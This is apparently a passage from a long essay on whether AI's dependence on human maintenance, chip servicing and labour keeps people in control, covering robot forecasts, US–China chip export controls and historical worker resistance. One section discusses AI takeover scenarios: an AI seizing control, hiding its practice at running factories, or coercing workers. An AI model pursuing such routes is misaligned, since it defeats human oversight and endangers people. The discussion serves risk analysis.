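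In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides the transition into three thresholds. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce anything at all there without people. They reach "parity" when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if everyone left. People could lose much of their bargaining power by the time AI production reaches parity, even though it would still suffer badly without them.

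The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects AI to depend on people for much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

One of his reasons is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI alone could make existing robots much more useful.

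Lee considers repair at least as important. A skilful robot is of little use to a business if its elbow motor wears out after a week. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits are the reasons. He thinks that once a robot has all the necessary abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach the hundred million or more robots that could replace people.

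He also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Restarting the fabs might take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

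This reply is strongest for the fabs, where demand far exceeds supply, and weaker for the many small industries that supply them, where there is much less to gain from training an AI. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on such robots arriving.

Cotra also considers a route without conventional robots, in which a very intelligent AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny self-replicating machines. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

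In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) is more pessimistic about AI's prospects. He lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including self-repair and the supply of spare parts, and concludes that complete independence could take over a century at current levels of technology. But the difficulty ratings behind this estimate came from language models, so it adds little to Cotra's or Lee's judgement.

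### AI that directs human workers

Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which AI supplies the expertise and people do the physical work. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers would be needed. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee expects tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. A robot may do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, but someone has to be there for the other 1%. The same is true of logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables.

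Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. On Lee's figure, directing workers by earpiece would hardly reduce their number, but it would make them much easier to replace. A technician who knows how to fix a rare machine can use that knowledge to bargain, but workers who follow instructions through an earpiece can bargain only by organising. This would be hard for millions of workers in many countries and easier for a few thousand. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs because a few thousand would also be easier for an AI or its owners to coerce or bribe.

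### Robots in late 2026

Both would revise their forecasts depending on how robots develop, and robot production is growing very quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI in the United States each shipped a few hundred at most.

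Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the full year. Its later count for the first nine months was over 38,000, according to a Russian newspaper report, Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

Other counts differ. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives global shipments of 19,100 for the first half, while Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites an industry report that puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000. The higher figure may use a looser definition of a humanoid.

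Few of these robots do maintenance work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IDC (2026), another research firm, reported that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. According to Vedomosti, industrial use was still mostly experimental late in the year.

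Robots have begun to do some of this work. Global Times describes humanoids that inspect electrical cabinets for State Grid, China's main electricity company, in several provinces. It also describes climbing robots that examine a large storage tank in four days, a job that takes workers 15 days to a month. These machines find faults, which is a good part of maintenance, but people still have to fix most of them.

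Robotic hands are improving too. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made over 15,000 hands and now offers one with touch sensors over its whole surface. This bears directly on Lee's first objection, but the claim comes from the maker, and a sensitive hand may still break too often to be worth using. Industry insiders in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) also warn that mass production is not yet commercial success, which they think depends on long-term operation at real sites.

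The number of robots at work will depend heavily on how long each one lasts. IDC expects shipments of about 510,000 robots in 2030, which implies growth of roughly 79% a year from 50,000 in 2026. If that rate continued, manufacturers would ship about 9 million robots in 2035 and would have shipped 21 million in total by the end of that year. That total is close to the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess, and it would be reached just before her ten-year date. But if each robot lasted only a week, as in Lee's example, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. The projection also depends on nine years of uninterrupted growth and on robots being able to do a maintenance worker's job, which today's robots mostly cannot.

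### Whether dependence protects people

AI Impacts argues that until AI can maintain itself, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make replacement chips. It was responding to a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which everybody on Earth suddenly falls over dead.

An AI might hope to learn the necessary skills afterwards, but its survival would then depend on abilities it had never tried. AI Impacts thinks people would notice if the AI practised beforehand, because chipmaking is much harder to hide than bad intentions. The AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to help, but it would need a great many of them, all over the world. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its survival, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

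One reader objected that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The point about practice also looks weak, because companies are already automating chip factories and power systems for profit. People would notice an AI learning to run these systems, but they would see a successful product and not be alarmed.

Even if the argument holds, it rules out only one kind of disaster. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. The systems would have a reason to keep people alive and working, much as Butler expected, without having any reason to give them a say in decisions.

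Yamakawa raises the possibility that humanity might deliberately delay self-sufficient AI to keep its leverage, though he worries that this could bring people into conflict with AI that is meant to preserve itself. A delay would also require every fab, mine and power company to turn down automation that would make it money. Each would gain by going ahead while the others waited, which is the trap Butler describes.

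## Withholding repairs and parts from China's chip factories

China's chip factories need engineers and spare parts from a few foreign toolmakers, and since 2022 the United States has used that need to hold back China's production of advanced chips. This is the closest case to a government withholding maintenance from machine intelligence, although it is only a partial test. American engineers left some Chinese factories, but in late 2026 ASML was still servicing lithography machines in China, which are the hardest machines for the country to replace.

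### Why chip tools need their makers

A lithography machine, or scanner, uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. Etching machines carve the patterns with electrically charged gas, and inspection machines look for tiny defects. All of these machines degrade with use. The scanner's laser weakens and its moving parts drift, the gas erodes the inside of the etching chamber, and inspection machines lose their calibration and miss defects. Their manufacturers supply replacement parts and diagnostic software, and the manufacturers' engineers have usually seen the same fault in other factories.

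Small losses of accuracy matter because a chip works only if every step succeeds. Suppose making a chip takes 60 critical steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. The yield, or share of chips that work, is then 0.999^60, which is 94%. If poor maintenance lowers the success rate of each step to 99.5%, the yield falls to 74%, even though every machine is still running.

Chinese chip factories have particular reason to worry about losing repairs and parts. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale to China of a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, according to the Dutch news site IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and they make finer patterns by exposing the same wafer several times. This method takes more steps, and the machines must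 be better tuned because each exposure has to line up with the one before.

It is uncertain how soon output would suffer without ASML's help. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields would degrade after 12 to 18 months but cites no source. A delay of about that length is plausible because a factory can stockpile parts, take more from idle machines and hire former ASML engineers. If the figure is right, a government that withholds servicing gives its target a year or more to find substitutes.

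### The rule that sent American engineers home

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on 7 October 2022. According to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they covered Chinese factories that made processors with non-flat transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with at least 128 layers.

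This rule applied to people as well as goods, which export controls usually don't. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required "U.S. persons" to have a licence to support the production of such chips in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, along with anyone in the United States. Support included servicing machines that fell outside American export law, so an American who worked for a Dutch company could break the rule by repairing a Dutch machine. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the factory had a Chinese owner and would decide case by case if the owner was American or from certain allied countries.

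The limits on people took effect on 12 October. That week ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory in Wuhan. Lam expected the new rules to reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

In December 2022 the US government also put YMTC on its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The research firm TrendForce then predicted that YMTC might leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. That prediction was wrong, and YMTC was apparently still operating in 2026, when Congress proposed to restrict it and four other Chinese companies by name. Losing foreign engineers evidently did not close the company, though its survival doesn't show how much production it lost or how far its expansion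 fell behind schedule.

### Dutch and Japanese licences

Withdrawing American staff did less to restrict lithography, because ASML could still send Dutch engineers, so the United States needed the governments of other toolmaking countries to act too.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September, and a year later it replaced the United States as the licensing authority for two older models. These rules still allowed large sales. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

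The United States could also claim authority over foreign machines directly. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American controls to more goods made abroad. The legal basis is that the goods contain American parts or were made with American technology. Allied toolmaking countries received exemptions, which Congress later considered removing.

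### The proposal to stop servicing

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) in the US House of Representatives. The bill defined servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. All such work at restricted factories would require a licence, which officials would have to refuse. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would impose its own on their companies.

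In this first version, the restricted sites included those of Chinese toolmakers, so the companies trying to build substitutes for ASML's machines would have lost foreign components at the same time as their customers lost foreign repairs.

Lawmakers soon softened the bill. The committee's substitute text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies 240 days and dropped the instruction for officials to refuse every servicing request. It still called for officials to certify that they reviewed those requests under the same presumption of denial as requests to export equipment.

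Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed. The bill would let toolmakers service restricted machines in China only with American permission, so how much maintenance China lost would depend on how many licences officials granted.

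The committee text allows one extension of the deadline but acknowledges that China could use the extra time to stockpile machines. It also forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. The ten actors in Butler's trap face a similar problem, because a country that withholds its tools alone may just lose the sale to another country.

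The allies objected more to who would decide than to the aim. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

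### What Chinese factories produced anyway

China's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes 7-nanometre-class chips without extreme ultraviolet light. Its production lines rely widely on ASML and Nikon scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. China has no domestic equivalent for volume production. The Chinese company SMEE has developed a scanner, but nobody has confirmed that a factory uses it.

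Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's advanced chip output at under 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000, apparently per month, within one to two years. Huawei is SMIC's main customer for such chips and designs the Ascend processors that many Chinese companies use for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026 and expected its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

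Huawei would probably have sold more chips if SMIC could have made more. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. They also describe SMIC's yields as substantially lower than TSMC's, but give no percentage.

China's chips also lag in quality. Ariel Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that SMIC's latest process packs transistors more densely than before, but that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor found it was still much less efficient than foreign rivals. Less efficient chips can still train AI, but they need more electricity for the same work.

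SMIC itself has prospered. It earned a record $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, and used 93.7% of its capacity, compared with 68.1% in early 2023. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes this mostly to export controls, because Chinese AI companies that can't order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung have to pay SMIC's prices.

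These results are weaker evidence of technical progress than they look because, according to SMIC's co-chief executive, growth came mostly from AI-related parts other than central and graphics processors, including power-management chips. Revenue rose again, to $3.19 billion, in the third quarter, and Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes observers who consider the move to domestic chips irreversible. Ma writes for Global Times, so that judgement needs independent support.

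Chinese toolmakers have grown too. NAURA, one of the largest, increased its annual revenue from about 15 billion yuan in 2022 to about 30 billion in 2024. It makes etching and deposition equipment, where Chinese companies have had more success than in lithography.

### What ASML could lose

ASML's servicing work in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, according to figures IO+ cites. SMIC alone was earning about $12 billion a year at its second-quarter rate. If SMIC's factories could not run for long without ASML's help, ASML would lose far less by withholding servicing than its customers would. ASML has most of the leverage by the test that Winner applied to the household and its electricity company.

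A Chinese chipmaker is unlikely to keep buying scanners from a company that may refuse to repair them. IO+ estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from roughly 30% in 2025. The company can probably survive without that market, but it has a strong reason to oppose a ban.

ASML would also have to weigh Chinese law. A foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment under decrees China issued in 2026. IO+ points out that ASML might then be unable to obey both countries.

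### China's counter-lever

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some lasers, including those in chip tools. In April 2025 it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals. In October it announced much wider rules, under which foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case. China was claiming authority over foreign-made goods much as the United States had done.

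Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. China had therefore used foreign dependence on its supplies to loosen controls that relied on its own dependence on foreign supplies. The MATCH Act would partly undo that bargain by writing into law restrictions on all the subsidiaries and affiliates of five Chinese companies.

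China's restrictions on rare earths also gave the United States a reason to depend less on Chinese supply. In July 2025, a few months after the first licences, the US Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which owns the country's only large rare-earth mine. China's spending on toolmakers has the same purpose. Mines and refineries are much easier to copy than ASML's scanners, so China's leverage may weaken sooner than the leverage held by countries that supply chipmaking tools.

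### Delay or independence

The best evidence that the controls delayed China by years is the equipment it could not buy. TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and eight years later SMIC's best process was still in that class. The controls cannot explain the whole gap, since SMIC was already several years behind when the Dutch government blocked an equipment sale to it in 2019. But the shortage of advanced capacity and the low yields are what one would expect from a chipmaker that has money and customers but lacks the machines.

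Most of that delay came from withholding new machines. Only a small part can have come from withholding repairs, because ASML kept servicing many of the scanners that make the chips. The evidence that export controls as a whole cause delay is therefore stronger than the evidence that withholding repairs alone would.

Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Dassen has billions of dollars of sales to protect, but there is some market evidence for his argument. Before 2022 Chinese chip designers could order from TSMC, and many had little reason to give SMIC the orders that would help it improve. Now they must, and a survey of 60 Chinese technology executives found that their companies planned to raise the share of their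 AI chip budgets spent on domestic products from 30% to 46% within a year. Critics also warn, according to IO+, that Chinese chipmakers cut off from servicing might take their scanners apart and copy them.

The opposing view is that China would have sought independence anyway. It set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the American rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsors the bill, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continuing to sell and repair the machines would keep China dependent only for a while, and the United States might as well cut off sales and repairs while China still needs them.

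The disagreement is mostly about how much the controls changed China's pace. They probably didn't create the ambition, but they gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to share it. Both readings can be true, because Chinese factories can fall behind for years while the country becomes less dependent. The delay is easier to see so far, since China still lacks a proven scanner for volume production, and even in that survey the executives planned to spend more than half their budgets on foreign chips.

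In all of this, the United States was using maintenance to compete, in Butler's terms, rather than trying to slow machine intelligence itself. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, gives "winning the AI race against China" as one purpose of the bill. American companies and their suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea kept their engineers and parts, and had good reason to build faster while a rival was short of chips.

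Slowing the technology would require governments to withhold tools and servicing from their own chip suppliers too. ASML would then risk its sales to every advanced chipmaker, not just the fifth of its business that comes from China. The restriction would also work only if China agreed to it or still depended on foreign engineers, and the present controls give China good reason to refuse and to end that dependence.

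## Workers who resisted machines

American engineers left China's chip factories in 2022 because their government required it. Workers have also resisted machines for their own reasons, and in England between 1811 and the early 1830s many smashed them. They never stopped a technology permanently, though farm labourers may have delayed one by years. Modern unions have far more legal power, but they have mostly used it to win a share of the income from machines.

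### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who named themselves after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 by breaking stocking frames, knitting machines invented more than two hundred years earlier. The knitters earned their living on these frames and did not want to abolish them. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap stockings from cut-up cloth, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or lowered pay rates. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the customary terms.

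In Yorkshire the Luddites came closer to opposing the technology itself. Croppers, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that did the same work with much less labour. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made destroying a stocking frame a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

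Some knitters won higher rates for a while. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate their trade, but the Lords rejected it. The croppers fared much worse. In an 1817 petition, they counted 72 gig mills in Yorkshire, up from five in 1806, and reported that more than a thousand of their 3,378 men had no work.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking of this kind "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal in Britain from 1799 to 1824, and workers who could not lawfully strike could put pressure on an employer by wrecking his frames. The phrase fits the knitters better than the croppers, who wanted the machines gone.

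### The Swing riots

In 1830 farm labourers rioted against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. The riots began in Kent that August and were called the Swing riots after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. By the end of the year rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines.

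The machines were not the only possible cause of the riots, because the harvest had been poor and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached the countryside. To measure how much the machines contributed, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared the combined data with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

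That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared a riot. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so soil affected how many machines a parish had. They argue that soil affected riots only through the number of machines. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they also had fewer riots. Before 1830, soil had made no difference to unrest.

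In the simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots, while the average parish had 0.31 riots. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per recorded machine. This larger figure is probably too high for a single machine, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had published advertisements mentioning one. If the records include one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect of each would be nearer 0.7 riots, which is still large.

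Labourers also rioted less over machines when they could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth consider this result suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller groups.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

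Even so, the labourers may have achieved more than the Luddites. In their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. *Rage Against the Machines*, an early working-paper version of the Caprettini and Voth study, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this finding, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Mechanical threshing became normal later in the century, when contractors took steam-powered machines from farm to farm.

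Farmers had less reason than mill owners to hold out. Winter labour was cheap, and a farmer who dismissed his threshers helped pay for their poor relief through local taxes. Some magistrates in Norfolk advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates not to do so.

### Automation on the American docks

Unlike the English rioters, dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States have a strong union and a legal right to strike. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work on 1 October 2024. The strike lasted three days, raised shipping prices and delayed cargo at three dozen ports, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). The dockworkers returned when the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to raise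 pay by 62% over six years. The two sides postponed the question of automation and settled it in January 2025.

The union and the employers disagreed most about semi-automated cranes that stack containers in the yard. In an essay quoted by Recycling Today, the union's executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, wrote that these cranes do 95% of their work automatically and that the real issue was "job elimination". The employers argued in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that ports with no spare land need denser stacks to handle more cargo, and that this can benefit workers too.

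The resulting agreement, USMX's *Master Contract*, runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may install more of the disputed yard cranes and have people operate them remotely, but each new crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks and a ship at the same time.

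The union has no veto over other new technology. An employer must first negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a machine and influence how many people work with it, but an employer who persists will probably be able to install it.

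The contract also reserves the repair of cranes and other container equipment for ILA members, whatever powers that equipment in future, and requires employers to provide any training they need. Dockworkers have in effect made keeping the maintenance work a condition of accepting machines. Containers destroyed much of their old work, but an older clause makes employers pay charges on containerised cargo that ILA members have not packed or unpacked. These charges, the first of which dates from 1960, give dockworkers part of the savings from containers by supplementing their wages and paying for their health care.

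Port operators complain that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). Automation may explain little of any gap, because the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If so, the bans mostly cost employers the wages they might have saved, and the ports' customers little.

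### Strikes at the chipmakers

In May 2026 workers came close to stopping part of the supply of AI hardware. More than 48,000 Samsung employees in South Korea, most of them in memory chips, planned to strike for 18 days. *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* (Liu and Seo, 2026) reports that the workers wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses and an end to the bonus cap of half their annual pay. A court ordered workers in safety operations to maintain normal staffing, so production would not have stopped completely.

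Samsung and its union reached a deal an hour before the strike was due to begin, after the labour minister mediated. Samsung agreed to set aside 10.5% of its chip division's profit for an uncapped special bonus. The Korea Herald's *Samsung's strike-averting wage deal passes union vote* estimates that a memory-chip worker earning 100 million won a year could receive about 600 million won (around $400,000) in total bonuses for 2026. Nearly 74% of those who voted approved the deal.

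The strike would have made an existing shortage worse, but its direct effect on AI would have been modest. Samsung had 22% of the market for AI memory in late 2025. If it had produced nothing for 18 days while its rivals kept producing as usual, the world would have lost about four days' output of that memory, plus whatever Samsung lost in restarting its factories. Workers would have needed to strike for much longer, or persuade those at SK Hynix to join them, to cause a long delay in AI development.

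Joint action would have been difficult, since even Samsung's own workers could not stay united. A union representing its consumer electronics workers, who gained much less from the deal, asked a court to block the vote. Soon afterwards, the largest union lost so many members that it lost its majority status (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

Production workers at SK Hynix rejected one pay offer by 25 votes, then accepted another that paid more of their bonuses in cash (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix union approves revised pay deal after 25-vote rejection*). Workers at Samsung also objected to a planned chip investment in the Honam region, in a dispute about where the company should make chips (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project*).

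Workers outside the chip industry can also delay its construction projects. In June 2026, a strike by transport workers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted construction at Samsung and SK Hynix sites, according to *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026). Builders need concrete for chip factories and can't stockpile it because it sets within hours.

### Why construction unions support data centres

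American construction unions have become some of the data-centre industry's best allies. Local 26, the electricians' union around Washington, D.C., says its members build 97% of the data centres in its area (Hsu, 2026, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*). One of its apprentices was working 60 hours a week at $43 an hour before overtime and saving for a house.

Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, says in AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) that data centres "would still be getting built" if his members refused the work. He may be underestimating their influence, since he also says that they work on more than 90% of American data-centre projects. But a contractors' association suggests that only about a third of the labour on such projects is unionised, so non-union firms could probably take over much of the work. A national boycott might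 therefore cause a serious delay without stopping construction. A boycott around Washington could have a greater effect.

Some construction union members don't share their leaders' enthusiasm for data centres. *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (Labor Notes, 2026) reports that members of nine union locals complained about working conditions and losing power on the job, and that many feared higher electricity bills. National leaders of the nurses', flight attendants' and office workers' unions want to limit data centres, mainly because they expect employers to use AI for surveillance and automation. These unions have more reason to want construction stopped, but their members don't build or wire data centres.

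### What gives workers leverage, and why they use it for pay

Winner's comparison of the household and the electricity company explains much of this. The croppers had a scarce skill until the shearing frame replaced it, and after that an employer lost little by dismissing them. Dockworkers are hard to replace at short notice, and an enormous amount of other people's business has to pass through a port. Samsung's memory workers were in a similar position because customers were short of chips and had only two other large suppliers.

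Workers also have to be organised and protected by law. A dockworker who refuses alone to operate a crane will lose his job, but 45,000 refusing together can close a coast's ports. The Luddites were well organised in places, but the state could punish their actions with death. Legal protection also has limits. The Samsung injunction restricted how far a lawful strike could go, and the dockworkers gave up most of their right to strike until 2030 in exchange for their contract.

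Power workers probably have the strongest position, since data centres have backup fuel for only a few days. In May 1974, loyalist workers in Northern Ireland cut electricity output as part of a general strike, and the power-sharing government collapsed within two weeks. Those workers wanted a political result, not a pay rise, so strikes can be about more than wages.

Workers usually bargain over wages rather than over what their employer makes, partly because employers can compromise on money. Samsung could offer 10.5% of profit when the union wanted 15%, but it could not have compromised in the same way on a demand to stop making AI memory. A union that won such a demand would also have put its own members out of work. American law requires employers to bargain over pay and working conditions, but generally not over whether to be in a particular business.

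The deals give workers a stake in the technology. According to Yonhap's *Two-thirds of Samsung union members cast ballots on 1st day*, Samsung will pay the special bonuses in company shares over at least ten years if the chip division meets profit targets. Its workers will therefore lose money if demand for AI chips falls. Hughes's idea of momentum fits this case well, since a group that might have resisted the system now has a reason to defend it.

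Some workers have refused to build things they thought harmful. In the early 1970s, builders' labourers in New South Wales turned down paid work on more than 40 projects in and around Sydney, mostly to protect parkland and old neighbourhoods. Several of the places protected by these "green bans" survive. But the labourers had plenty of other jobs during a building boom, and the bans largely ended after the national union took over the state branch in 1975. Some employees of AI companies have called for a slowdown, but the people who make the chips and buildings have shown little sign of joining them.

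### Whether resistance only moves the work elsewhere

Critics of this resistance argue that it can't stop people from using a machine and only changes where they use it. For example, after Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved to Devon and prospered, and the workers of Loughborough lost their jobs along with the machines.

Some industries can move work away from resisting workers more easily than others. A farmer can't move his wheat fields to a quieter county, which helps explain why rioters with hardly any organisation may have delayed threshing machines longer than the Luddites delayed textile machines. Ports fall somewhere in between. Importers sent some cargo through US east-coast ports when labour talks dragged on at west-coast ports in 2022 and 2023, but unloading goods for New York in Rotterdam would be impractical. A chipmaker can build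 its next factory in another country, but this takes years and does not end a strike at its existing factories.

Data centres can move more easily than any of these, because many can serve customers far away. Don Slaiman of Local 26 argues that if unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. He is probably right if unions refuse in only one state. But developers also need land, fibre-optic connections and a lot of electricity, and residents are blocking some of the alternative sites. Labor Notes reports that about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses and that five states have suspended approvals. In Maryland, local politicians put a project on hold even though the developer had promised $110 million for local schools and amenities.

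A union boycott would be much harder to escape if it coincided with bans like these. So far, the construction unions have mostly opposed them. In Maine, they campaigned against a proposed statewide moratorium that was later vetoed.

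## How reactor designs and AI hardware became locked in

Workers who refuse to build a technology often face resistance from its customers as well as their employer. As a design gains customers, more engineers understand it and more suppliers make parts for it, which gives the next customer a reason to choose it too. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that this process can make one design permanent even if half its customers would have preferred another.

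### Arthur's model

In the model, customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once between technology A and technology B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both groups get more from a technology the more people have already adopted it.

Take a customer who prefers A. With no other adopters, A is worth *a* to her and B is worth *b*. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value. If *n*_A people have adopted A and *n*_B have adopted B, she will choose B when

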